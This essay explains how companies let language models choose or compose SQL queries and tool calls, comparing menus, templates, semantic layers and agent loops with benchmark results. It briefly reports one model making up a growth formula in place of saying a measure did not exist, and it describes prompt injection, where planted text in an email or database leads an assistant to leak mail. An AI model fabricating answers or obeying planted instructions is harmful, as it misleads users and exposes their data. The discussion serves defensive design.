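# When a language model may compose its own queries and tool calls: measuring errors and widening permission in stages

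## Choosing an approved option and composing an action

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and produces text in reply. Companies connect these models to their databases and software so that the text can trigger actions, such as searching sales records, issuing a refund or emailing a customer. They then have to decide whether the model may only choose among actions that people have prepared or may compose its own.

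### Queries, tool calls, workflows and agents

Most companies keep their records in databases, which hold them in tables much like those in a spreadsheet. An insurer, for instance, will have a table of claim payments, with one row for each payment and columns for the amount, the date and the kind of policy. To get an answer out of the table, someone sends the database a query, a short instruction in a formal language, usually SQL. This query adds up what an insurer paid in home claims from July to September 2026:

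```sql
SELECT SUM(amount)
FROM claim_payments
WHERE product = 'home'
  AND paid_on >= '2026-07-01'
  AND paid_on <  '2026-10-01';
```

The query adds up the amounts in the table of claim payments, including only home insurance payments made on or after 1 July and before 1 October.

A language model can write such a query but cannot run it. It writes a structured request, known as a tool call, that names a tool (here, a function that runs queries) and supplies the inputs. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result to the model as text. Sending an email works the same way, with a recipient and a message as the inputs. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call this software the harness in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a study written for the Australian government. The harness is an obvious place for a company to set limits, since nothing the model writes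 takes effect until the harness acts on it.

Tool calls can follow a sequence that people set in advance or one that the model works out as it goes. Anthropic's developer guide *Building effective agents* calls the first kind of system a workflow and the second an agent. In a workflow, programmers fix the sequence in code and the model carries out individual steps. IBM Research's *Large language models revolutionized AI. LLM agents are what's next* gives the example of an employee who asks how many vacation days are left. The system looks up the facts in the personnel database, works out the number with a calculator and includes it in the reply, following steps that an engineer has scripted.

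An agent runs in a loop. The model takes an action, reads the result and uses it to choose the next action, until it stops. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) describes a program that runs the same model repeatedly, each time giving it the user's request, the latest result and a summary of earlier ones. Whenever the model writes code that uses a tool, the program executes it. The first output with no code in it is the answer.

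The label "agent" is a poor guide to how much a model may decide. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, surveyed the research and found no standard definition. People disagree even about quite simple systems, such as one in which a model reads a question and picks one of twelve prepared reports to answer it. Maya Murad of IBM Research would probably call this system an agent, because she uses the term once a model is free to decide which tool to use. Anthropic would call it a workflow, specifically "routing". Reid and colleagues would not call it an agent either, because it has no loop.

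### One request, four set-ups

A hypothetical insurer has a data assistant that answers questions staff type in plain English. A claims manager asks it, "What did we pay in home claims last quarter?" The insurer could have set up the assistant in at least four ways.

In the most restricted version, the model chooses from a menu of reports. Analysts at the insurer have written twelve, checked the query behind each and given each a title. The model reads the manager's question and returns the number of the report that fits, say number 7, "Home claims paid, last full quarter". Software runs report 7 and shows the manager the figure under that title. If the manager wants the figure for water damage alone, and no report splits payments by cause, the assistant can only reply that it has no report for that.

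With a template, the analysts write the query once and leave blanks, which could be the two dates in the query above. The model works out that "last quarter" means July to September and fills in 1 July and 1 October, but it cannot change the rest of the query. The manager can now ask about any period, but still not about water damage.

The insurer could instead give the model a description of the tables and let it write the whole query. The model may well write the same five lines the analysts would have. It can also add a line for water damage, split the total by region, or leave out a particular storm, even if nobody at the insurer has thought of the question before.

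The widest version is an agent with a query tool and an email tool. The manager asks the same question and wants the answer sent to the regional offices. The agent might look up which tables exist, total the payments, compare them with the previous quarter, run two more queries because the total has jumped, write a summary and send it. The agent chooses these steps itself. Each depends on the result of the one before, so choosing the wrong table at the start affects every later step, and the email reaches eleven inboxes before anyone notices the error. Anthropic warns of such compounding errors in its guide and recommends extensive testing in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do no damage.

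| Set-up | Who wrote the action | Number of possible actions | Could people review them beforehand? | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks a report | Analysts | 12 | Yes, every one | A refusal, or now and then the wrong report |
| Fills in dates | Analysts, except for the dates | Millions of date pairs | Yes, by checking one query and limiting the blanks | A refusal, or the wrong period |
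| Writes the query | The model | No practical limit | No, only one by one as they come | A plausible wrong number |
| Plans queries and sends an email | The model | No practical limit, in any order | No | A plausible wrong number that others have already received |

A large number of possible actions can still be easy to check. Ten years of records contain about 6.7 million pairs of a start date and a later end date, each of which gives a different query. These queries differ only in the dates, so checking one amounts to checking them all, provided that software rejects dates that make no sense. A query written from scratch has to be checked in full, because a mistake could be in any line.

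Suppose the payments table also records the date on which the customer reported the claim. If a model filters on that date instead of the payment date, its query is valid but answers a different question. The database returns a number of about the right size, with no error message. Ganz and Perigaud (2026) emphasize this problem in *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*, which tested two ways of answering eleven insurance questions. They report that failures appeared as "a plausible but incorrect answer" when the model wrote its own SQL, but as an error message when it used a semantic layer, a set of reviewed definitions from which software builds the query.

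Ganz and Perigaud work for dbt Labs, which sells a semantic layer, and they slightly overstate the contrast. The guarantee holds only if the model names the right measure. A menu has the same weakness, since a model that picks "Home claims reported" over "Home claims paid" also delivers a wrong number with no error message. In one of Ganz and Perigaud's own trials, Claude Opus 4.6 got only about 87% of answers right through the semantic layer, on questions that the layer covered, while the other three models scored between 95% and 100%. But a menu puts a title above the figure, which a manager who knows the business can check at a glance, whereas checking a query the model wrote itself takes someone who reads SQL.

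### Composing, access and approval

An organisation can decide separately whether a model may compose its own actions, what it can access, and whether a person must confirm an action before it takes effect. People arguing about how far to trust a model often treat these as a single decision.

OWASP, a non-profit body that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, makes a similar separation. Its *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* traces the damage that models do through their tools to excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy. In its example, an assistant summarises a user's incoming mail through a plug-in that can also send mail. An attacker sends an email containing instructions, and the assistant follows them, searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding it. The developer could have prevented this by choosing a plug-in that only reads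 mail (functionality), by logging in to the mail service with read-only rights (permissions), or by making the user press "send" on every message (autonomy). Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in OWASP's 2026 list, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

OWASP's "functionality" is close to, but not quite the same as, freedom to compose. It includes open-ended tools that let the model compose, such as one that runs any command on a computer. But it also includes a plain send function that nobody needed, which a model can misuse without composing anything very inventive.

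A narrow tool can be more dangerous than a broad one. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute and Oxford study of 177,436 publicly available agent tools, sorts tools by how general they are and by whether they read, analyse or change things. One example tool lets the model search the whole internet with any query, but it can only read. Another only sends cryptocurrency. Stein also distinguishes an agent's tools, which define what it can do, from its autonomy, which is how much it does before a person steps in and depends on how the system is configured.

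The insurer can decide how freely the model composes separately from what its actions can change. SQL has one command for reading records (SELECT) and others for changing, adding and deleting them (UPDATE, INSERT and DELETE). If the assistant logs in with an account that can only read the claims tables, the database will refuse everything else, so the model can compose any query without being able to alter records. A model that composes nothing and only chooses among three reviewed actions, such as paying a claim, closing a claim or writing to all policyholders, can still cost the insurer money or affect every customer with one wrong choice.

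Even with read-only access, a query the model composes can show medical reports to an employee who has no right to see them, if the model's account can read those reports. OWASP recommends running each action with the permissions of the person who requested it, and enforcing those permissions in the database rather than relying on the model to decide what is allowed.

The word "approval" is also confusing because it has two uses. The twelve reports are approved options, which analysts reviewed once, in advance. A manager who reads a draft email and presses "send" approves one action, at the moment it happens. An insurer can have either kind of approval without the other. A nightly report may run from a reviewed query with nobody watching, and a model may compose every query while an analyst reads each one before it runs. FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI Governance Framework for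 agentic AI* summarises the framework as also treating human approval separately, with checkpoints for it under one heading and limits on an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data under another.

A model's freedom to compose actions and its access often widen together, which may be why people confuse the two. Stein estimated from downloads that tools that change something rose from 27% to 65% of all tool use between November 2024 and February 2026. General-purpose tools, such as those that operate a browser or an entire computer, drove the increase. An organisation that installs one of these tools expands both what the model can compose and what it can reach.

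### What the wider permission is for

The case for letting a model compose its own actions rests on coverage, the share of real requests that the approved options can answer. Nguyen, Lai and colleagues (2024) object in *DynaSaur* that a fixed set of actions restricts what an agent can plan and do, and that people must think of and build every action in it. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a review of agent designs, describes a shift from predefined calls towards code that the model writes, and counts restricted scope as the safety advantage of the older approach.

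The dbt Labs test shows the limit of a restricted route. Three of its eleven insurance questions required more links between tables than the semantic layer could express, and it scored zero on those with every model. Free SQL could attempt them, but dbt Labs' *Historical Comparison (2023 vs 2026)* points out that free SQL has no built-in way to recognise a link that is likely to go wrong. Ganz and Perigaud then had a language model draft three more table definitions, after which the semantic layer could answer all eleven questions. Poor coverage is therefore not by itself a reason to allow free composition, because the insurer can also add approved options, as long as the missing questions are few enough and similar enough to be worth an analyst's time.

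Some builders have gone back towards fixed steps. In *Building an internal agent*, an engineer at the company Imprint describes starting out convinced that a model with tools could handle workflows of any complexity, but later supporting code-driven workflows as well, because software solves some problems more simply, cheaply and quickly. Anthropic similarly advises adding complexity only when it demonstrably improves the outcome.

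Suppose staff put 100 questions a week to the insurer's assistant, and the twelve reports answer 70 of them correctly. The other 30 go to an analyst or go unanswered. If the model may write queries for those 30 and gets 24 right, staff gain 24 correct answers but also receive six wrong numbers, with nothing to show which six are wrong. If the model writes the queries for all 100 and errs at the same rate, it adds another 14 wrong numbers on questions the reports were already answering correctly. A manager who wants a rough sense of the quarter may accept six errors for 24 correct answers, but an auditor will not. When does the gain in coverage outweigh the added errors, given the insurer's questions, its database and how its staff use the answers?

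## The forms between a fixed menu and free composition

The insurer can move from twelve reports to free SQL through several intermediate forms. These differ in what the model reads and what it decides, and ordinary software does the rest.

| Form | What the model reads | What the model decides | Errors ruled out | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menu | The question and the report titles | Which report to run | A faulty query | The wrong report |
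| Template | The question and reviewed queries with blanks | Which template fits and what goes in the blanks | A wrong table, link or formula within the template | The wrong template or a wrong value |
| Semantic layer | The question and the names of the measures | Which measure, filters and groupings to use | A wrong formula, or a link that counts rows twice | The wrong measure or filter |
| Fixed plan | The question and a list of tools | All the tool calls and their order, before any data comes back | An extra step set off by something in the data | A bad plan, or planted text inside a planned step |
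| Program | The question and a list of tools | The same, plus conditions and loops | The same | The same, plus bugs in the code |
| Open loop | The question, the tools and every result so far | Each next step | None | All of these |

### Menus and templates

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) calls the menu the action-selector pattern. It compares the model to a switch statement, which sends each input in a program down one of several fixed branches. In the insurer's case, software checks that the number the model returns is on the list and shows the manager the report's figure, which the model never sees. Templates fall under the same pattern, and one of the paper's examples is a prepared SQL query with placeholders.

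An analyst has checked every query that such an assistant can run, so the assistant can err only by choosing the wrong query or, with a template, by filling in the wrong values. However, a menu covers fewer requests. In one of the paper's case studies, a furniture retailer's chatbot compares each customer's message with a list of approved requests and acts only if one is similar enough, so it will block a harmless request that the developers did not think of. Another case study covers an assistant that finds and sorts the files on someone's computer. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues conclude that a menu there would shift most of the work to whoever designs the commands and lose most of the benefit of having a language model.

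### Forcing a model to follow a template

*Reliable Answers for Recurring Questions* (Jivani, Maheshwari and Sarawagi, 2025) describes TeCoD, a system that means analysts don't have to think up every template themselves. It makes templates from questions people have already asked and the correct queries experts wrote for them. It works in five steps.

1. Software replaces the constants in each old query, such as names, dates and amounts, with blanks. The result is the template.
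2. A language model rewrites the old question in several other ways. Software blanks out the constants there too, and stores the phrasings with the template.
3. When a new question arrives, software looks for the stored phrasings closest to it in meaning. The template behind the closest one becomes the candidate.
4. A second, much smaller model, trained for this purpose, compares the question with the candidate's phrasings and judges whether they ask for the same thing. The majority verdict counts. If it is no, the main model writes its own SQL, with similar old questions as examples.
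5. If the verdict is yes, the main model writes the query, but software lets it choose only what goes in the blanks.

The last step uses constrained decoding. A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Before each token, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and software then picks one, usually a likely one. In constrained decoding, the software first sets the probability of every token the template doesn't allow at that point to zero, then picks from the rest. Suppose the insurer's template specifies `paid_on`, and the model gives 60% to the reporting date and 30% to the payment date. The software removes the reporting date, so the payment date goes into the query. In a blank for a number, it allows only tokens that can form a number.

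Running the filter on every token is slow, so TeCoD prepares the fixed parts of each template once and has the model fill in only the blanks. This takes about half as long as ordinary constrained decoding, or less.

Jivani and colleagues tested the system on BIRD, a public collection of database questions with reference queries. They measured execution accuracy, the share of written queries whose result matches that of the reference query. These are the percentages for four of their eight models, on questions for which a matching template existed but the system still had to find it:

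| Model | Sees three similar examples | Told to follow the template | Forced to follow the template |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeS-1B | 50.7 | 54.6 | 86.9 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 62.5 | 78.3 | 89.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.9 | 84.2 | 89.2 |
| XiYanSQL QwenCoder 14B | 79.9 | 90.4 | 88.1 |

Enforcing the template in software helped the weakest model most. CodeS-1B hardly improved when it was only told to follow the template, but gained another 32 percentage points when software enforced it. The strongest of the four models did slightly better without enforcement. Jivani and colleagues suggest that a capable model may be able to make up for a badly chosen template, which it cannot do when software holds it to that template.

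I would expect smaller gains in practice.

The gains were smaller in a test on just 73 BIRD questions. Its templates came from other real questions in the collection, whereas a language model had written the matching questions for the larger test. Forcing the template gave between one and eleven more correct answers than showing three examples, depending on the model. These questions were easier for the models to begin with, which left less room for improvement. All eight models are small, with 1 to 15 billion parameters, so a company that uses one of the strongest current models will probably see less improvement.

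TeCoD still got about 8–12% of the matched questions wrong. Sometimes it picked the wrong template, but more often the model put a wrong value in a blank. One question concerned account 3 and a total of 3,539, and the model entered 3539 for both. In another case, a quotation mark inside a French title led the model to keep writing SQL inside the blank, which the filter permitted because it allowed any text there. An insurer can prevent some of these errors by making a blank accept only valid dates, for example, or only its product codes.

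Picking the template is hard. Software that relied on similarity alone found the right template for 64% of the BIRD questions that had one, and correctly rejected 83% of those that had none. The trained model raised these figures to 92% and 89%. TeCoD still picks a template for the other 11% of questions that have none, and the resulting query is bound to be wrong. This lowered accuracy on unmatched questions by 3–7%. A menu has the same weakness, since the model must detect when none of the twelve reports answers the manager's question.

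### How often questions repeat

A template is useful only if someone asks the same kind of question again. Jivani and colleagues examined the questions that executives at a large bank had sent to the administrators of its main data warehouse. They assigned questions to the same template if their queries differed only in the constants. Templates that occurred once accounted for 30% of the questions, and templates that occurred twice for about 22%. They estimate that more than half of the questions, taken in sequence, would have matched the template of an earlier question.

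The questions are spread unevenly across templates. Out of every 100 questions, 30 have a template to themselves, 22 share 11 templates, and the other 48 belong to templates that occur three times or more. The first question of each kind has nothing to match, so at least 41 questions go unmatched and coverage cannot exceed 59%. If coverage is above 50%, as estimated, fewer than nine templates account for the group of 48, nearly half of the bank's questions. The other 41 templates together save the administrators only 11 queries.

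An insurer with similar habits would get most of the benefit from its first few templates. Each later one would add very little, and 40 to 50 of every 100 questions would still need an analyst or a freer form. This estimate comes from a single bank, and a longer record would turn some of the one-off questions into repeats. But the bank's executives were writing to people who could answer anything, so no menu limited what they asked. If the insurer estimates coverage from its assistant's own logs, the figure will probably be too high, because staff stop asking for things the menu has never been able to provide.

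Only the constants in a template may vary, so "claims paid by region" and "claims paid by cause" count as two templates even though they use the same measure. A semantic layer treats them as one measure with two groupings.

### How a semantic layer builds a query

A semantic layer restricts which links and filters a query may use, according to the survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026). *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (2026) says that analysts usually record in it which table to trust for which kind of question, the formula for each measure, the links between tables and any oddities in how the data is stored. They also add rules for ambiguous wording, such as whether "last quarter" counts back from today or from the latest date in the data.

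Suppose the manager wants last quarter's home claims split by cause of damage. The model writes a short request, here in a simplified version of the format that Kim, Khoeurn and Yoon (2026), in *A Semantic-Layer-Mediated Agent for Natural Language to SQL over Heterogeneous Enterprise Databases*, use:

```json
{
  "metrics":  ["claims_paid"],
  "filters":  ["product = 'home'",
               "paid_on >= '2026-07-01'",
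               "paid_on < '2026-10-01'"],
  "group_by": ["cause_of_damage"]
}
```

The request contains no formula and no links between tables. Software adds those from the definitions, and the same request always produces the same SQL. dbt Labs' *About MetricFlow* compares the definitions to a map, with tables as places and the links between them as roads. MetricFlow, the company's query builder, looks for the best route. For the manager's request, a program of this kind would go through four steps:

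1. It looks up `claims_paid` and finds that this means the sum of the amounts in the table of claim payments.
2. It finds the cause of damage in a different table, `claims`, and sees that both tables contain a claim number.
3. It checks that the link is safe, which it is, because each payment belongs to exactly one claim.
4. It writes the query.

```sql
SELECT claims.cause_of_damage, SUM(claim_payments.amount)
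FROM claim_payments
LEFT JOIN claims
  ON claim_payments.claim_id = claims.claim_id
WHERE claim_payments.product = 'home'
  AND claim_payments.paid_on >= '2026-07-01'
  AND claim_payments.paid_on <  '2026-10-01'
GROUP BY claims.cause_of_damage;
```

At the third step, the software must sometimes refuse. Suppose the claims table also holds a reserve for each claim, the money the insurer has set aside for it, and the manager asks for total reserves by payment date. Linking the tables turns a claim with a €10,000 reserve and three payments into three rows, so adding up the reserves gives €30,000. This is called a fan-out, and according to dbt Labs' *Joins*, MetricFlow does not allow links that cause one. It also follows at most two links to reach a grouping, because longer routes can be ambiguous. Three of the insurance questions in dbt Labs' *LLM Semantic Layer Benchmark* exceeded that limit.

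The database company Snowflake's documentation page *Querying semantic views* has a similar example. A measure that counts each customer's orders cannot be split by order date, because it has one value per customer and a customer may order on many dates. The database returns an error for such a query, and a separate command lists the groupings the measure allows.

Refusals like these prevent only the errors that the vendor's rules cover. Snowflake's *Semantic views* announces that one type of request will soon fail with an error instead of returning a value picked arbitrarily from each group. Until that change, the semantic layer itself could produce a silent error. Snowflake also lets a request define a new measure by applying a sum or a count to a column. An insurer that wants only reviewed measures would have to block this.

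A semantic layer covers far more requests than a list of templates of the same size. Ten measures and twenty groupings allow 2,110 requests that each combine one measure with up to two groupings, before counting filters and dates, though the software would refuse some of them. But a semantic layer can't answer a request for a measure that nobody has defined, and dbt Labs itself describes limited coverage as the trade-off. The bank's one-off questions would fit only if they combined familiar measures in new ways rather than needing new ones.

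Some systems loosen the form to cover more queries. Kim and colleagues' request format cannot express some structures, such as a query within a query. Their model therefore uses the semantic layer to learn the correct table names, formulas and links, and then writes the final query itself. The software does not guarantee that whatever the model adds is correct. The recurring failures Kim and colleagues found were mistakes in these additions, along with links and columns missing from the definitions.

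*GROUND* (Pillai, 2026) also lets the model write the query, but software checks it against the definitions before it runs. Pillai tested this on four models with 40 deliberately awkward questions about US vehicle-safety complaints, running each question three times. No query omitted a required filter or showed a user another manufacturer's complaints, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the same checks did the scoring. The software could not make a model report that a measure did not exist. When a question asked for "year-over-year change", which nobody had defined, Claude Opus 4.8 made up a growth formula in all three runs. Llama 3.3, the weakest of the four models, followed all the filter and access rules but got only 25% of the results right.

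### Plans and programs written before the data comes back

A request to look something up and email it to the regional offices takes several tool calls. The model can decide their order before it has read any data or as it goes along, and this timing makes a large difference to security.

The attack on the mail assistant in OWASP's example is a prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions that someone has planted in text it reads, such as an email or a database record. This works because the model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart.

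Menus, templates and semantic layers keep the model from reading text planted in the database, as long as software passes the result straight to the user. In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model does work with results, but it must commit to a plan first. It reads the manager's request and lists the tool calls that will total the payments, write a summary and email it to the eleven regional offices. Software starts carrying out the list only after the model has written it. Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, call the two parts the planner and the executor, and note that the executor can be a cheaper model or plain code.

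If the second step uses customers' descriptions of the damage and one description contains planted instructions, those instructions can spoil the summary. They cannot add a fourth step or change the addresses, because both were fixed before the model read any of the descriptions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give a similar example of an assistant that emails someone's schedule to his boss. A calendar entry can alter the text of the email but not who receives it.

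The protection is weaker if the plan leaves details open. When a user asks an assistant to tell "my regular collaborators" about a holiday, the assistant has to look up who they are, so the data it finds can influence who gets the email. A plan may also name the commands but not the files they will act on. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that permission to find and move files is enough to put confidential ones in a public folder.

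A fixed plan does not protect against the model's own mistakes. If the planned query filters on the wrong date, the executor will still run it and email the result. But a person or a program can inspect the plan before it runs.

The code-then-execute pattern replaces the list with a program. The program can call tools, use conditions and loops, and pass text to a second model that has no tools. For the insurer, it might total the payments for each region and email only the offices where they rose by more than 10%. The data now affects what happens, but only through a rule that the model wrote before seeing the data. A program is more flexible than a list, but a bug in it can affect every pass through a loop.

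Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply these ideas to an agent much like the insurer's, which answers questions from databases by writing SQL and then analyses the results in Python, a general-purpose programming language. They consider four designs:

| Design | Usefulness | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Full access, with the model reading all results | Anyone can analyse the data without knowing SQL or Python | Planted text or a malicious user can cause leaks, changed records or harmful code |
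| The model writes the query and the analysis code but never reads the data | The model can no longer judge whether the data answers the question; a single query with analysis and charts still works | Planted text in the database cannot reach the model, but a malicious user still can |
| Python runs in a sandbox | No loss | Information can still leak through the results |
| A person or an automatic filter approves each transfer of data | Too many requests for a person; a filter blocks some harmless ones | Attackers can fool filters, and lists of what to block go out of date |

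These verdicts rest on argument, not measurement, but the second is right about a real drawback. Suppose the database stores the product as "household" and the model filters on "home". The query returns nothing. A model that could see the empty result would probably try again, but one that never reads the data cannot, unless its program already handles empty results. Keeping data away from the model therefore stops planted instructions but makes some ordinary errors more likely. This may not be worthwhile if outsiders cannot write anything into the insurer's tables, but claims records are full of text that customers wrote.

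### The open loop

The open loop is the ordinary agent loop, which Del Rosario and colleagues call ReAct, short for "reason and act". It suits tasks where the second step depends on the result of the first, such as finding out why claims jumped last quarter. The agent might see that most of the increase came from one region, look at that region by month, and trace the increase to a storm.

This form doesn't rule out any type of error. Text in any result can influence any later action, so the only limits are what the agent can access and any checks on its actions. Del Rosario and colleagues add that such agents can get stuck repeating a failed call, and that they lose track of the whole task because they plan one step at a time. They also say that planning everything first often improves reasoning and task completion, a claim they take from LangChain, which makes software for building agents.

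In practice, a system can combine a fixed plan with an open loop. Del Rosario and colleagues recommend letting the planner revise its plan when a step fails, and describe systems in which a small open loop carries out each step. Both approaches make the agent more adaptable but lose some of the fixed plan's protection, because the model again chooses actions after reading the data. The insurer could keep more of that protection by telling the planner only that step two failed, without showing it the returned text.

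## How restricted and free composition compare

Few experiments compare restricted and free set-ups on the same questions, and most come from companies that sell one of the two. The test closest to the insurer's case uses dbt Labs' eleven insurance questions. Ganz and Perigaud asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex each question 20 times in each set-up, so each model made 220 attempts per set-up. In the restricted set-up, the model used a semantic layer, which dbt Labs sells. In the free one, it read a description of every table and wrote the SQL itself.

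### Eleven insurance questions

On the original tables, both models got 64.5% right with free queries and 72.7% with the semantic layer. With the semantic layer, both models lost points only on the three questions it cannot express.

| Share of correct answers (%) | Eight covered questions | Three uncovered questions | All eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, free queries | 62.5 | 70.0 | 64.5 |
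| GPT-5.3 Codex, free queries | 51.2 | 100.0 | 64.5 |
| Either model, semantic layer | 100.0 | 0.0 | 72.7 |

Free queries did worse on the questions the semantic layer covers than on those it cannot express. Three questions are too few to generalise from, but an insurer shouldn't assume that the requests its approved options don't cover are the hard ones.

Sonnet's 62.5% is five questions out of eight. In a smaller trial, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 scored about 62.5% at all four levels of reasoning effort, so they probably got the same three questions wrong each time. The GPT models rose from 50% to 65% with more reasoning. If a model makes the same mistake every time, taking the majority of three answers returns the same wrong number.

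With the three extra tables that a language model drafted, the semantic layer reached 98.2% with Sonnet and 100% with GPT-5.3 Codex. Free queries improved too, to 90.0% and 84.1%.

These figures are probably higher than an insurer would get. The language model was told to make all eleven questions answerable, so the new tables fit the test, but staff will also ask questions the tables weren't designed for. Free queries had a further advantage because the database has only 15 tables, so its whole description fitted in the prompt. Ganz and Perigaud concede that including the whole description isn't practical for larger databases.

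### Free queries only after a refusal

Ganz and Perigaud recommend the semantic layer for figures that have to be right and free SQL for exploratory questions it doesn't cover. The insurer could build this into its assistant, which would try the semantic layer first and let the model write SQL only after a refusal. dbt Labs did not publish a score for this mixed design, but its figures allow an estimate. For Sonnet on the original tables, the semantic layer gets eight questions right and free SQL gets 70% of the other three:

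(8 + 3 × 0.70) / 11 = 91.8%

For GPT-5.3 Codex, which got all three right, the same sum gives 100%. These are Sonnet's results out of 220 attempts:

| Set-up | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free queries only | 142 | 78 | 0 |
| Semantic layer only | 160 | 0 | 60 |
| Semantic layer first, then free queries | 202 | 18 | 0 |

The mixed design on the original tables does slightly better than free queries on the improved ones. It also puts all 18 errors in one place. The assistant can label the 60 answers that came from free SQL, and a manager then knows to be careful with those and can rely on the other 160. If the model writes every query, the 78 errors can be anywhere. (Some of the 78 may have been queries that failed to run, which staff would at least notice.)

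This calculation assumes that the model reliably refuses questions the semantic layer doesn't cover. If it instead picks a similar-sounding measure, the semantic layer returns a number and the system doesn't fall back to free SQL. TeCoD, the template system described earlier, correctly rejected 89% of the questions that had no template. At that rate, Sonnet's score would fall only from 91.8% to 89.7%, but about seven of the 220 answers would be wrong and labeled as reviewed measures, so staff would be unlikely to check them.

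A false refusal does less damage because the covered question goes to free SQL, where Sonnet still gets 62.5% right, and the answer comes with a warning.

The insurer's twelve reports leave 30 questions a week open. At Sonnet's 70% accuracy, free queries would answer 21 of them correctly and nine incorrectly, with all the answers labelled. Ganz and Perigaud got that 70% by repeating only three questions, so the insurer would need to measure the rate on its own questions.

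### Restriction or better information

A semantic layer restricts the model, because software builds the query, and also informs it through reviewed definitions. Free SQL in the dbt Labs test had neither the restriction nor the definitions, so we can't tell from the test which matters more. The information may account for some of the difference, since adding the three extra tables raised the accuracy of free queries by about 20 to 25 percentage points without restricting the model.

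Cube, another company that sells a semantic layer, tested the information in a semantic layer without enforcing its use in *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, a benchmark from April 2026. Three models each wrote one query for each of 99 scored questions about a retail database with 25 tables, once with only the description of the tables and once with an added document of about 2,200 tokens. In this document, an analyst had written down what a semantic layer usually records. The models were free to ignore it.

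| Model | Right without the document (%) | Right with the document (%) | Questions gained | Questions lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.5 | 67.7 | 22 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.5 | 68.7 | 30 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5 | 68.7 | 27 | 4 |

The document raised every model's score by 17 to 23 points. That gain is too large to be chance, but each score has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the test could not pick up small differences between the models.

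Many of the gains came from facts that a model could not have worked out from the table descriptions. The inventory table, for instance, holds a daily count of each product in each store. Without the document, models often added up the counts for all days and reported about a thousand times the real stock. A model could make the same mistake with an insurer's month-end reserves by adding them up across months.

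Human experts also need this kind of information. The Cube paper cites a result from BIRD, a public collection of database questions. Adding one sentence of background to each question raised GPT-4's score from 35% to 55% and human experts' score from 72% to 93%.

Cube's test has some weaknesses. A Claude model graded the answers, although it graded them the same way with and without the document. The analyst who wrote the document knew the data, though not the final wording of the questions. The models also had only one try and never saw their results, whereas an agent could retry after getting an absurd stock figure.

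Even with the document, the models got almost a third of the questions wrong. Many of those questions required percentiles, correlations or elaborate queries that the document did not define. Cube did not test whether forcing the models to use the definitions would have helped further.

The template experiment by Jivani and colleagues comes closer to an answer because it held the information constant. Enforcement helped the weakest model far more than the strongest, so strong models may apply a formula they have read with little enforcement.

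Older results suggest that checking can help too. According to *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, Sequeda and colleagues (2023) raised GPT-4's accuracy on a large insurance database from 16.7% to 54.2% by letting it query a formal description of the business concepts. A 2024 follow-up reached about 72% by using software to check the queries against that description. GPT-4 is far weaker than current models, so the gain from checking may well be smaller now.

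Pillai gave one model 100 questions about a synthetic car-dealership database in four set-ups. With the definitions in its prompt, the model got the formulas right, but 35–47% of its queries broke the rules on which dealers' records the user could see. When software checked each query and sent faulty ones back, violations fell to zero, but this used about five times as many tokens as plain free SQL.

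This is weaker evidence for enforcement than it looks, because the set-up that had only the definitions also left out the access rules, and a model can hardly follow a rule it hasn't seen. The experiment shows that definitions don't replace access rules, but it doesn't show how often a model would break a rule it had read. An insurer should still enforce the rule for medical reports, because even a rare failure would be serious.

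### A semantic layer that the model only consults

The highest-scoring system of this kind gives the model thorough information and only lightly restricts its final query. Kim and colleagues tested it in June 2026 on Spider2-snow, a set of 547 difficult tasks on realistic company databases. Their agent runs on Gemini 3 Pro and is not allowed to look up the raw table descriptions, but it can send up to 20 trial requests to the semantic layer before it writes the final query itself.

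The agent solved 515 of the 547 tasks, or 94%. Earlier systems without a semantic layer solved between 2% and 31%, but the gap overstates what the semantic layer contributes. Those systems ran on older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, and they had no written knowledge about each database. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier systems lacked this knowledge and say that their result reflects the system as a whole. They did not run Gemini 3 Pro without the semantic layer, which would have been the most useful comparison.

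Two of the three authors work for DAQUV, the company whose system they tested. The authors warn that people who maintain a semantic layer while watching a benchmark score may write the expected answers into it. An insurer could do the same by accident if it kept improving definitions against one fixed list of test questions, so it should set aside some questions that it uses only for testing.

The agent failed on some tasks because the semantic layer lacked a link or a column, and an analyst can fix such a gap once for everyone. The model's own mistakes, such as mishandling nested time periods or rules for rounding and ranking, are harder to prevent because the software never checks that part of the query. The agent solved only 10 of the 18 tasks in the smallest group, which came from databases built for Snowflake.

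By contrast, Bodo, which develops the query language PyDough, also restricted the final query. In Muller-Molina (2026), *How PyDough Reached 100% Accuracy on dbt's Semantic Layer Benchmark*, a DeepSeek model answered dbt Labs' eleven questions in PyDough, which takes the links between tables from a prepared map. The model got all 220 attempts right on the original tables, including the three questions that dbt Labs' semantic layer could not express. The semantic layer's refusal of those three was therefore a limit of that product, and a more expressive language can restrict links and still answer them.

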